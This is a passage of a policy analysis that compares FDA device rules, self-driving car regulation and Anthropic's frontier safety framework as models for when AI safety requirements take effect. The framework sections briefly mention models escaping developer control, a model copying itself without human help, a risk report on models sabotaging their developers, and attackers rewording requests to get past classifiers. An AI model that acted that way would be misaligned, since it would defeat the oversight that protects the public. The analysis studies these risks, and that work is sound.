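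He attributes the fall to lawsuits. According to the FDA's summary, the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that patients could sue under state law over a device cleared through 510(k). In 2008 it blocked such claims over a device with full approval, because the FDA had fixed that device's design. A company whose device leaves class III therefore loses some legal protection and has more reason to be careful. For AI, this suggests that a lighter requirement before deployment is safer where injured people can sue afterwards.

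Rogers' result should not be generalized to new devices. Most of the device types that moved down had been in use for years, and regulators had judged that they could manage the risk. His study supports relaxing a strict requirement once there is a record, but it provides little evidence about starting with a lenient one.

### Why the direction of change matters

The history supports requirements that vary by class, with the strict class as the default for anything new and dangerous. It gives much less support to starting leniently and tightening later. Lowering the class of a well-understood device seems to have worked well, but raising the requirement for metal-on-metal hips took four decades, even though Congress had already passed a law calling for it.

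Lock-in is only part of the reason. Tightening the rules meant more work for an understaffed agency, which could legally put that work off year after year. The 1990 law told the FDA to set a schedule for the remaining class III devices but set no final deadline. If an AI law temporarily exempts existing systems, it should include the end date, so that a regulator who falls behind cannot extend the exemption by default.

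A single strict rule would also have worked badly, because requiring a clinical trial for every modified thermometer would have left the FDA with even fewer people to review hip implants.

### How AI devices reach the market

By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries, most of them for reading medical images. About 97% had come through 510(k), and most of the rest through De Novo. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates of such devices and found that more than a third descended from a device without AI. A program that detects bleeds on scans might therefore trace its clearance back to a program that only displayed scans.

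The FDA can ask for clinical evidence under 510(k) when new technology raises doubts about safety, so a chain of this kind does not prove that a device went untested. But the published summaries often give little detail. In "Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use" (2025), Daniel Windecker and colleagues reviewed the summaries for 903 devices and found a clinical performance study reported for 56% of them and an explicit statement that there had been none for another 24%. Only 41 of the studies were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 12 were randomized.

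Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recall events affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation. Recalls are a crude measure, since people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used product. Even so, the early timing suggests that some of these faults could have been found before sale.

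The FDA has shown that it can do better. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The pass marks, fixed in advance, required it to detect at least 85% of the patients with significant disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

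This was an early reliability requirement, with the measure, level and test all settled before the system worked alone. It was feasible because missed cases are common enough to count in a trial of that size. IDx-DR also came through the De Novo pathway, so its special controls apply to later devices of the same type.

### Approving updates in advance

A hip implant stays the same after surgery, but an AI developer may want to change a model every few months, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes changes before making them.

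The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes, specifies how it will develop and test each one, including the score an update must reach, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without asking again. For example, the manufacturer of an eye-screening program might plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the update only if it still detects at least 85% of disease cases in a fresh set of images.

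This fits the timing problem well because the regulator sets the test while it still has leverage over the product, and the product can keep improving. Congress also addressed drift along the chain of predicates by letting a later device use only the originally authorised version as its predicate, not one updated under the plan.

However, the plan depends on the quality of its test, and it works only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. A company that builds on somebody else's general-purpose model may not know what next year's version will be able to do, so it would struggle to describe that change in advance.

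### Decision support and generative AI

In 2016 Congress excluded some medical software from this system. The exclusion covers certain programs that advise health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice and does not rely mainly on that advice. Programs that analyse medical images or advise patients directly do not qualify.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read this exclusion narrowly and treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under its revised guidance of January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements for such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

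The change means developers no longer have to add pointless options to a list. It also makes the doctor's review more important, but the guidance does not require anyone to measure how often doctors catch errors.

Generative AI fits the old categories less well because the FDA's method starts from an intended use and a chatbot will answer almost anything. The agency's digital health advisers discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when they focused on mental health. By the second meeting, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

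The heart-drug agents that ARPA-H is funding will have to go through the FDA. If the first is authorised through De Novo, it can serve as a predicate for later devices, unlike a device with full class III approval. The error rate the FDA accepts in that first agent could then become the standard for every one that follows.

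## Automated driving, where deployment began before a safety level was agreed

The makers of a heart-drug agent need the FDA's authorization before they can sell it, but no federal agency in the United States had to approve how well a self-driving car drives before it carried passengers. Google began testing automated cars on Californian roads in 2009. In 2017 Waymo, which grew out of that project, started running cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat, before anyone had agreed how safe such cars should be. Governments were still working out the answer at the end of 2025, when the United States and China together had about 8,000 driverless taxis, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

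### What the SAE levels measure

Laws and news reports usually describe automated cars by a scale that SAE International, an engineers' association, first published in 2014:

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or intervenes briefly | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
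| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | System | A person, when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | System |

The scale classifies driving features by who is responsible for what. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it intends people to use the feature, so a Level 4 shuttle would keep that level even if it crashed often.

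A higher level of automation isn't necessarily safer or more dangerous. Suppose a Level 2 system needs its driver to intervene once every 100 miles, and an alert driver misses one intervention in 1,000. That makes one uncorrected failure per 100,000 miles. If an improved version needs intervention only once every 10,000 miles, but its driver has stopped paying attention and misses one in five, that makes one per 50,000 miles. With these invented figures, the system could become 100 times more reliable while uncorrected failures became twice as frequent.

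### Three standards, two of them late

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization published in November 2011, adapts the industrial standard IEC 61508 to cars. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as an electrical fault that applies the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could keep control. The strictest of its four levels normally limits random hardware failures to fewer than one in 100 million hours. A car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to keep control, so some of its hazards move up a level.

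But a car can also kill someone when every part works as designed. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it couldn't predict her path. It had no category for a pedestrian outside a crossing. When it did recognise an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid false alarms. They relied on the human operator to react, but the operator was watching a video on a phone.

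ISO 21448 deals with this kind of hazard, where the design falls short or people foreseeably misuse it. Engineers list the situations in which the car is known to be unsafe, search for others nobody has thought of, and try to shrink both groups. ISO released a preliminary version in January 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The American safety organization UL published UL 4600 in April 2020. It requires the developer of a car without a human supervisor to write a safety case, and it lists hundreds of things the case should consider, but it doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance.

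So when Herzberg died, only one of the three standards existed, the one for broken parts. Publishing ISO 21448 earlier might not have saved her, since all three are voluntary in the United States. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's lack of oversight. Still, a reviewer could have found the missing pedestrian category on paper, without an operating record.

### Regulation by recall in the United States

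American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards and can force a recall if it finds a safety defect. The standards cover the equipment, on the assumption that a person will drive. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed letting driverless cars omit the brake pedal if they still stop within the required distance. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that the agency treats whether the car brakes at the right moment as a separate question. No federal standard covers this yet, although some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

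When regulators act only after deployment, addressing safety problems can take years. Tesla released Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in October 2015, but NHTSA did not require companies to report crashes involving automation until June 2021. It opened an investigation that August, after Teslas had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA later reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. Crashes continued after the recall, so in April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether it had worked.

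The retrofit was cheap because Tesla sent most owners the change as a software update. Most of the eight years went to establishing that there was a defect. Crash reports from 2015 onward would probably have shortened that time more than any numerical limit, because nobody could have checked compliance with a limit without the reports. According to Covington, NHTSA's May 2026 investigation of the developer Avride began with the reports the agency now collects and videos of several incidents.

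A system that relies on reports works only if the reports are honest. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The Cruise car mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, which was supposed to be its safe response to trouble, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and the company later admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

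Any requirement based on a company's record has this weakness, because the company whose permission depends on the record usually writes it. The twin-engine flight rules had the same weakness, but an airline would struggle to hide an engine shutdown from pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

### What Washington has and hasn't decided

NHTSA now wants to add tests of how automated vehicles drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would define "behavioral competencies" with objective tests and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency had withdrawn an earlier plan for a voluntary national programme in June. Companies had suggested that few of them would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

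Two bills in Congress would go further, but neither has become law. The SELF DRIVE Act would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated cars. It passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). At a hearing covered by Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected to a draft because it would require companies to write safety cases but not to submit them routinely to the government.

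Driverless trucks have wider support. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a highway bill that a House committee approved 62 to 2 in May. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also require a person aboard school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials. Grading the requirement in this way is sensible because a crash involving these vehicles is likely to do more harm. Congress put off the long-term highway bill until after the November elections and extended existing programmes only to 11 December 2026, according to AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov’t Funding*.

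### Approval in advance under UN rules

In Europe and Japan, authorities must approve a type of car before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, set the requirements for approving automated lane-keeping systems. It allowed them to drive at up to 60 km/h, and only on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams.

The regulation included a limit on driving behaviour that a test track can check. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the current closing speed v in metres per second, is more than

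v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second for a short delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the system has to avoid a crash whenever impact is more than about 1.2 seconds away. Below that, the regulators accepted that a crash might be unavoidable. Deriving and checking this number did not require a billion miles of driving, but it covers only a hazard that engineers could already describe.

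In June 2022 countries raised the top speed for automated driving to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Very little of the evidence for this can have come from use on the road. Honda had leased about 100 cars with a comparable system in Japan, and Mercedes-Benz had started selling its version in Germany only the month before. By contrast, twin-engine airliners usually needed a good service record before each extension of how far they could fly from an airport. Manufacturers still had to pass tests for the speed they wanted, up to the 130 km/h limit. Mercedes reached 95 km/h in Germany only in 2025.

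The same UN forum adopted much broader rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. For systems that do all of the driving, they require an audited safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after sale and stored driving data. The forum passed the same rules under two agreements. Under the first, the draft regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It would therefore take effect around the end of January 2027, although UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), had expected it within about a month. Countries that apply it will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the second agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA would still have to write its own rule before anything changed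 on American roads.

In Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*, François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted the rules, compared them with those for electric vehicles, which regulators had ready before the cars reached the market. The comparison works for most of Europe, where few people can yet ride in a driverless car, but not for Phoenix or San Francisco, where driverless cars already carry passengers.

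The new rules require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but there is no agreed test for this. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance that would require each manufacturer to explain how it had interpreted the phrase (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A manufacturer could compare its car with a mathematical model of a good driver or with a list of good driving behaviours. This gives manufacturers flexibility, but cars that pass by different methods might not be equally safe.

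### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain wrote almost the same phrase into law before it had driverless services. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles aimed at making the roads safer overall and automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of those principles, argues that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

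The draft has ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and interacting safely with emergency services, but no maximum crash rate. The UK government gives several reasons for leaving one out. The pilots will be too small to produce statistically useful crash data for some time. Crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crashes can also only be counted once the cars are in use, which is too late for the official deciding whether to authorise them.

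Examiners will instead assess behaviour, using a framework adapted from the human driving test. The test is appealing because it is familiar, but it works for people partly because examiners can assume that someone who stops for one school bus will almost certainly stop for the next. They can't assume the same of an automated car, so forty minutes of London traffic can show that it is able to drive safely but not that it will do so reliably.

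The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the law firm CMS expects the full scheme in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Until then, companies can apply to run pilots under regulations that came into force in May 2026. London has approved rides by Wayve and Uber with a licensed driver aboard, but the companies need separate approval to remove the driver (New Mobility News, *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides*, 2026). Britain has therefore set a written safety standard early but left most of the work of measuring safety until later.

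### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has published far more evidence than any other company. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its cars, driving without a person at the wheel, with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because Waymo's cars had few of these crashes. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The UK government also cites reductions of 92% in injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% in those with cyclists. By June 2025, Waymo's own data covered 96 million miles and showed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes of any kind.

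Waymo's employees did the research, but insurers' records support their findings. A separate study of 25.3 million miles compared Waymo's data with human drivers' claims data from the insurer Swiss Re. Injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo, and property damage claims were 88% lower. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better brakes and warning systems, but the reductions were still 90% and 86% when compared with recent human-driven cars.

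Human crash data are another weak point. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes never reach police records, whereas Waymo has to report nearly every crash, so researchers raise the human rate to compensate. This correction can't explain the result, because an 80% reduction would still be about 71% without it.

The published study couldn't have shown a difference in deaths, because at the usual American rate human drivers would have caused fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. The miles also came mostly from city streets in places with mild weather. The record covers only one company's cars, so it is no evidence about a Tesla or an Avride car.

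Crash rates also leave out much bad driving. Claims Journal reports that by July 2026 Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended motorway service because its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that they had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Waymo recalled another 3,500 cars after one entered a flooded road in Texas, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo is probably much safer than the average driver on ordinary trips, but these recalls suggest that its failures are concentrated in unusual situations, so a few million more ordinary miles won't reveal much about them.

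### Kalra and Groves on the cost of waiting

If cars like these save lives, more people will die if they are delayed. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation tried to estimate how many more deaths a delay would cause. They compared a policy that allows automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they compared the policies under 500 sets of assumptions about when each kind of car would arrive, how fast people would adopt it, and how much it would improve.

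The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly every case over 15 years, and it saved more or about as many in every case over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the difference as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the worst cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

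A much simpler calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose human drivers cause 35,000 deaths a year, and automated cars do a fifth of all driving whenever the law allows them. Over ten years of steady progress, developers can improve the cars from 10% safer than human drivers to 90% safer, with or without public use.

| What happens | Lives saved after 15 years |
|---|---|
| Cars go on sale now and improve for ten years | 66,500 |
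| Cars go on sale in year 10, already 90% safer | 31,500 |
| Cars go on sale now and never improve | 10,500 |
| Cars go on sale now, and a scandal keeps them off the road from year 2 to year 15 | 2,520 |

In the first row, selling the cars early does much better than waiting. Waiting would look even worse if developers needed public roads to improve the cars. But the result reverses if the cars don't improve after deployment, or if the deaths that happen in the meantime turn the public against them.

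The evidence on learning from deployment is fairly good, since a company can send a corrected program to its whole fleet. The evidence on public reaction is mixed. Uber suspended its road tests for nine months after Herzberg's death, and Cruise never recovered from its crash and the false report. But Waymo kept operating in San Francisco throughout, and the UK government's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* includes Waymo's claim that it provides more than 500,000 rides a week. The backlash fell more on Cruise, which had misled people, than on the technology.

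The case for the permissive policy also assumes that somebody can tell when a car is 10% safer. Showing so small a difference in deaths would take tens of billions of miles of driving, so a regulator who adopted the policy would in practice be relying on injury rates, simulations or the manufacturer. A car believed to be 10% safer might easily be 10% more dangerous. The case also assumes that automated miles replace human ones. If cheap rides led people to travel 20% farther in cars that were only 10% safer, deaths would rise by 8%.

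Waymo's history also makes the choice look less stark than the model does. Waymo tested for eight years before it removed the driver, and its injury rates were later about 80% below the human benchmark. It expected to be blamed for every crash and seems to have adopted something closer to the strict policy without any law requiring it, yet it still reached the road before almost everyone else.

The UK government has accepted a version of Kalra and Groves' argument. It rejects any standard above the careful and competent driver, partly because a higher one would delay the safety benefits. But under one of its principles, automated cars should also not disproportionately raise the risk for any group of road users. A total of lives saved would miss this, since a car that is 10% safer on average could still be more dangerous for cyclists.

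### Failures that come all at once

Kalra and Groves could add up deaths because car crashes mostly happen one at a time. Each crash kills a few people at most, investigators study it, and the next version of the driving system is a little better. An AI system that serves millions of people from one model may instead fail many of them at once.

Driverless cars have already shown a mild form of failing simultaneously. Smart Cities Dive describes how a number of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic when a power cut darkened traffic signals across part of San Francisco. One confused human driver at a dark junction is a nuisance, but a fleet that becomes confused all at once can delay ambulances. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city also complained about traffic jams on 4 July. These disruptions would not appear in a table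 of injuries per million miles unless someone died because of the delay.

Suppose a medical AI prevents 100 deaths a year through better everyday decisions, but each year there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that kills 10,000 people. On average, it causes as many deaths as it prevents. Yet there is about a 90% chance that no such fault would occur in its first ten years, and a regulator who waited for evidence of harm would then see 1,000 lives saved and no deaths caused. If the yearly chance were 2%, the system would on average cause twice as many deaths as it prevented, and there would still be about a four in five chance that the ten-year record showed no harm.

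Releasing updates in stages would catch some faults shared across vehicles, but not one that appears only after an outside event such as the San Francisco power cut, because by then every vehicle has the update.

The argument about learning also fails if the first serious failure can't be undone. Society can improve cars after a crash, so accepting some crashes in order to learn from them is grim but coherent. That reasoning doesn't extend to a failure that leaves nobody able to correct the system. Being slightly better than the people it replaces isn't a reason to deploy a system that could fail in this way, even if somebody could measure the improvement.

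An agent that adjusts heart drugs falls somewhere between the two. Most of its mistakes would harm one patient, and comparing it with ordinary clinics would be a fair test of those. But if it made the same mistake about a drug for every patient, it could affect everyone taking that drug before the first blood test came back. A regulator could accept a modest improvement over clinics for the first kind of error. For the second, it could limit how many patients a new version may treat until enough blood test results are in.

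## Frontier safety frameworks, where requirements follow capability

Limiting how many patients a new version may treat helps only if doctors can reverse the harm afterwards. The companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own rules for irreversible harm, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic or escaping its developers' control. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, set requirements according to what a model can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted something similar by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

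The frameworks mostly don't cover everyday error rates. A refill agent that got one dose in a hundred wrong could stay below every threshold, because giving a wrong dose doesn't require a dangerous capability. The frameworks are still useful evidence about timing, because companies wrote them before building the models they were meant to govern, and some of the requirements had to be met in 2026.

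### How a capability trigger works

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons shows the usual steps:

1. The company describes a threat. In this case, someone with an undergraduate science education uses a model to make and release a weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, which is the ability that would make the threat realistic. Here that is significant help for people with this background.
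3. It tests its models for that ability, for example with written questions, practical tasks or laboratory trials.
4. It leaves a warning margin, so that a test comes out positive before a model is actually dangerous.
5. It names the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs. Anthropic's include classifiers (programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model.
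6. It decides in advance what to do if the safeguards aren't ready. In 2023 Anthropic's answer was to pause.

The margin matters because companies test only periodically. Anthropic originally planned to test after each fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, or after three months of other improvements. It wanted the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase below the danger threshold. Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the warning and is next tested after a fourfold increase. A further 1.5-fold increase would then reach the threshold. At growth of ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, that takes about two months. If the pace doubles, to 81-fold a year, it takes about one. A company therefore can't wait for the warning before starting on a safeguard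 that takes a year to build.

Failure rates matter again for safeguards. Suppose a classifier blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests, and an attacker tries 3,000 differently worded ones. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic sets no maximum failure rate for its classifiers in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision of its framework. It commits to keeping them at least as robust as the first ones it built, much as the FDA compares a new device with an older one. The standard therefore depends on how robust those first classifiers were.

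### Detailed early levels and undefined later ones

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described in detail ASL-2, which covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3, which covered the next level of danger. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it rewrote the policy, models that would need them were still several generations away. To keep this gap from becoming a loophole, it promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below.

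This was a sensible compromise between acting early and waiting. Nobody had to guess in 2023 what a model of 2027 would need, but the requirements still had to be written before that model existed. Anthropic withdrew the promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

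An earlier revision, in October 2024, had already removed much of the detail. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could say how large a margin should be. It also corrected a premature constraint 13 months after setting it. Anthropic decided that its threshold for a model surviving and copying itself without human help was too low, so a model that reached it would no longer trigger ASL-3 safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation.

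When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make weapons, so it activated ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of users, who were more likely to get around the classifiers than to steal the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic will find it hard to convince sceptics because it relaxed the standard so soon before it took effect.

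Still, Anthropic had the safeguards when it needed them. It credits the policy for the classifiers, and Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its rewrite, agrees that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse. Most of the difficulty was organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product, partners that sold access to the models had to run them too, and somebody had to deal with customers whose innocent requests got blocked. A written goal endorsed by the leadership made it easier to get these people to cooperate. Karnofsky is less sure that this goal deserved so much effort.

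The requirement did not guarantee that the safeguards worked continuously. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its past estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A rule requiring regular end-to-end tests of the classifiers might have exposed the gap within weeks.

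Anthropic also rehearsed one requirement before it applied. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's models might act against their developers and contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, and published reviews by another internal team and by METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. They described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. A rehearsal like this takes little effort and shows whether anyone can carry out the requirement.

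### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, made far larger changes than the earlier revisions. It removed language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's commitment to pause had never been absolute. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle. But many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

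Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, it will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers has moved to the industry recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs.

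Its main argument is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If careful companies pause and others don't, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful ones lose their influence.

Karnofsky, speaking for himself, gives three further reasons that apply to such requirements in general. One is that the thresholds turned out to be unclear. He had imagined that a model would visibly cross a line early enough to prevent harm but late enough to persuade governments. Instead, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it couldn't show that the risk was low, and nine months later it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, end after companies have released stronger models. A company can reasonably take precautions on such evidence, but it has a weak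 case for asking everyone else to do the same.

Karnofsky also thinks unreachable targets distorted risk assessment. The level after ASL-3 seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by halting development, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had reached the threshold would therefore have greatly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public in his view. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models were not capable enough to reach the threshold or that the safeguards were nearly ready, though he does not believe anyone made an unreasonable call.

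His last reason is that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as a runner does better trying for a personal best than for a world record. Some early support comes from Anthropic, which set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It finished in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

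Karnofsky's targets start from what the engineers think they can do, whereas Concorde's regulators started from the accident rate they would accept. Karnofsky's approach is a good way to manage a department, but it gives no assurance that the result is safe, and he doesn't claim that it does. He thinks only regulation could keep the risk low.

Williams and Freund accept the argument about competitors, but they worry that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the Risk Reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, as it did before. Even so, they ended up more positive than they began. They argue that a company that maintains a promise it doesn't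 intend to honour has its own perverse incentive to claim that its model adds little to the danger.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher about thresholds, which he expects companies to change when they become inconvenient, but more generous about disclosure. After reading the August report, he admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports, since Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to reveal.

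### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gives a good test of Mowshowitz's expectation. The company fears that if AI greatly accelerates its own development, every other dangerous ability could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for it. It has rewritten the threshold repeatedly:

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
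| March 2025 | At a lower level, a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher; at a higher level, one that dramatically speeds up progress |
| February 2026 | A model that can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 | Much the same, with changes to how Anthropic would judge it |
| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress at twice the normal pace that is plausibly due to AI and likely to speed up further |

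Anthropic removed the lower level in February 2026. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. By then its tests could no longer show whether a model had reached that level, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A survey of so few people, all of them employees, is weak evidence for such an important decision.

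The July revision settled whether a threshold would be crossed if progress continued at its old pace only because AI was making up for a slowdown in everything else. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, and admitted that the distinction had been hard to put into words. The revision took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as they stood a week later. The report also incorporated a revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. None of this proves that Anthropic moved a threshold to avoid crossing it, but outsiders have no good way to tell a clarification from an evasion when the same company writes the definition and does the measuring.

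In that report, published in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. It expressed less certainty in the version it showed to METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of numbers in the private version.

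METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

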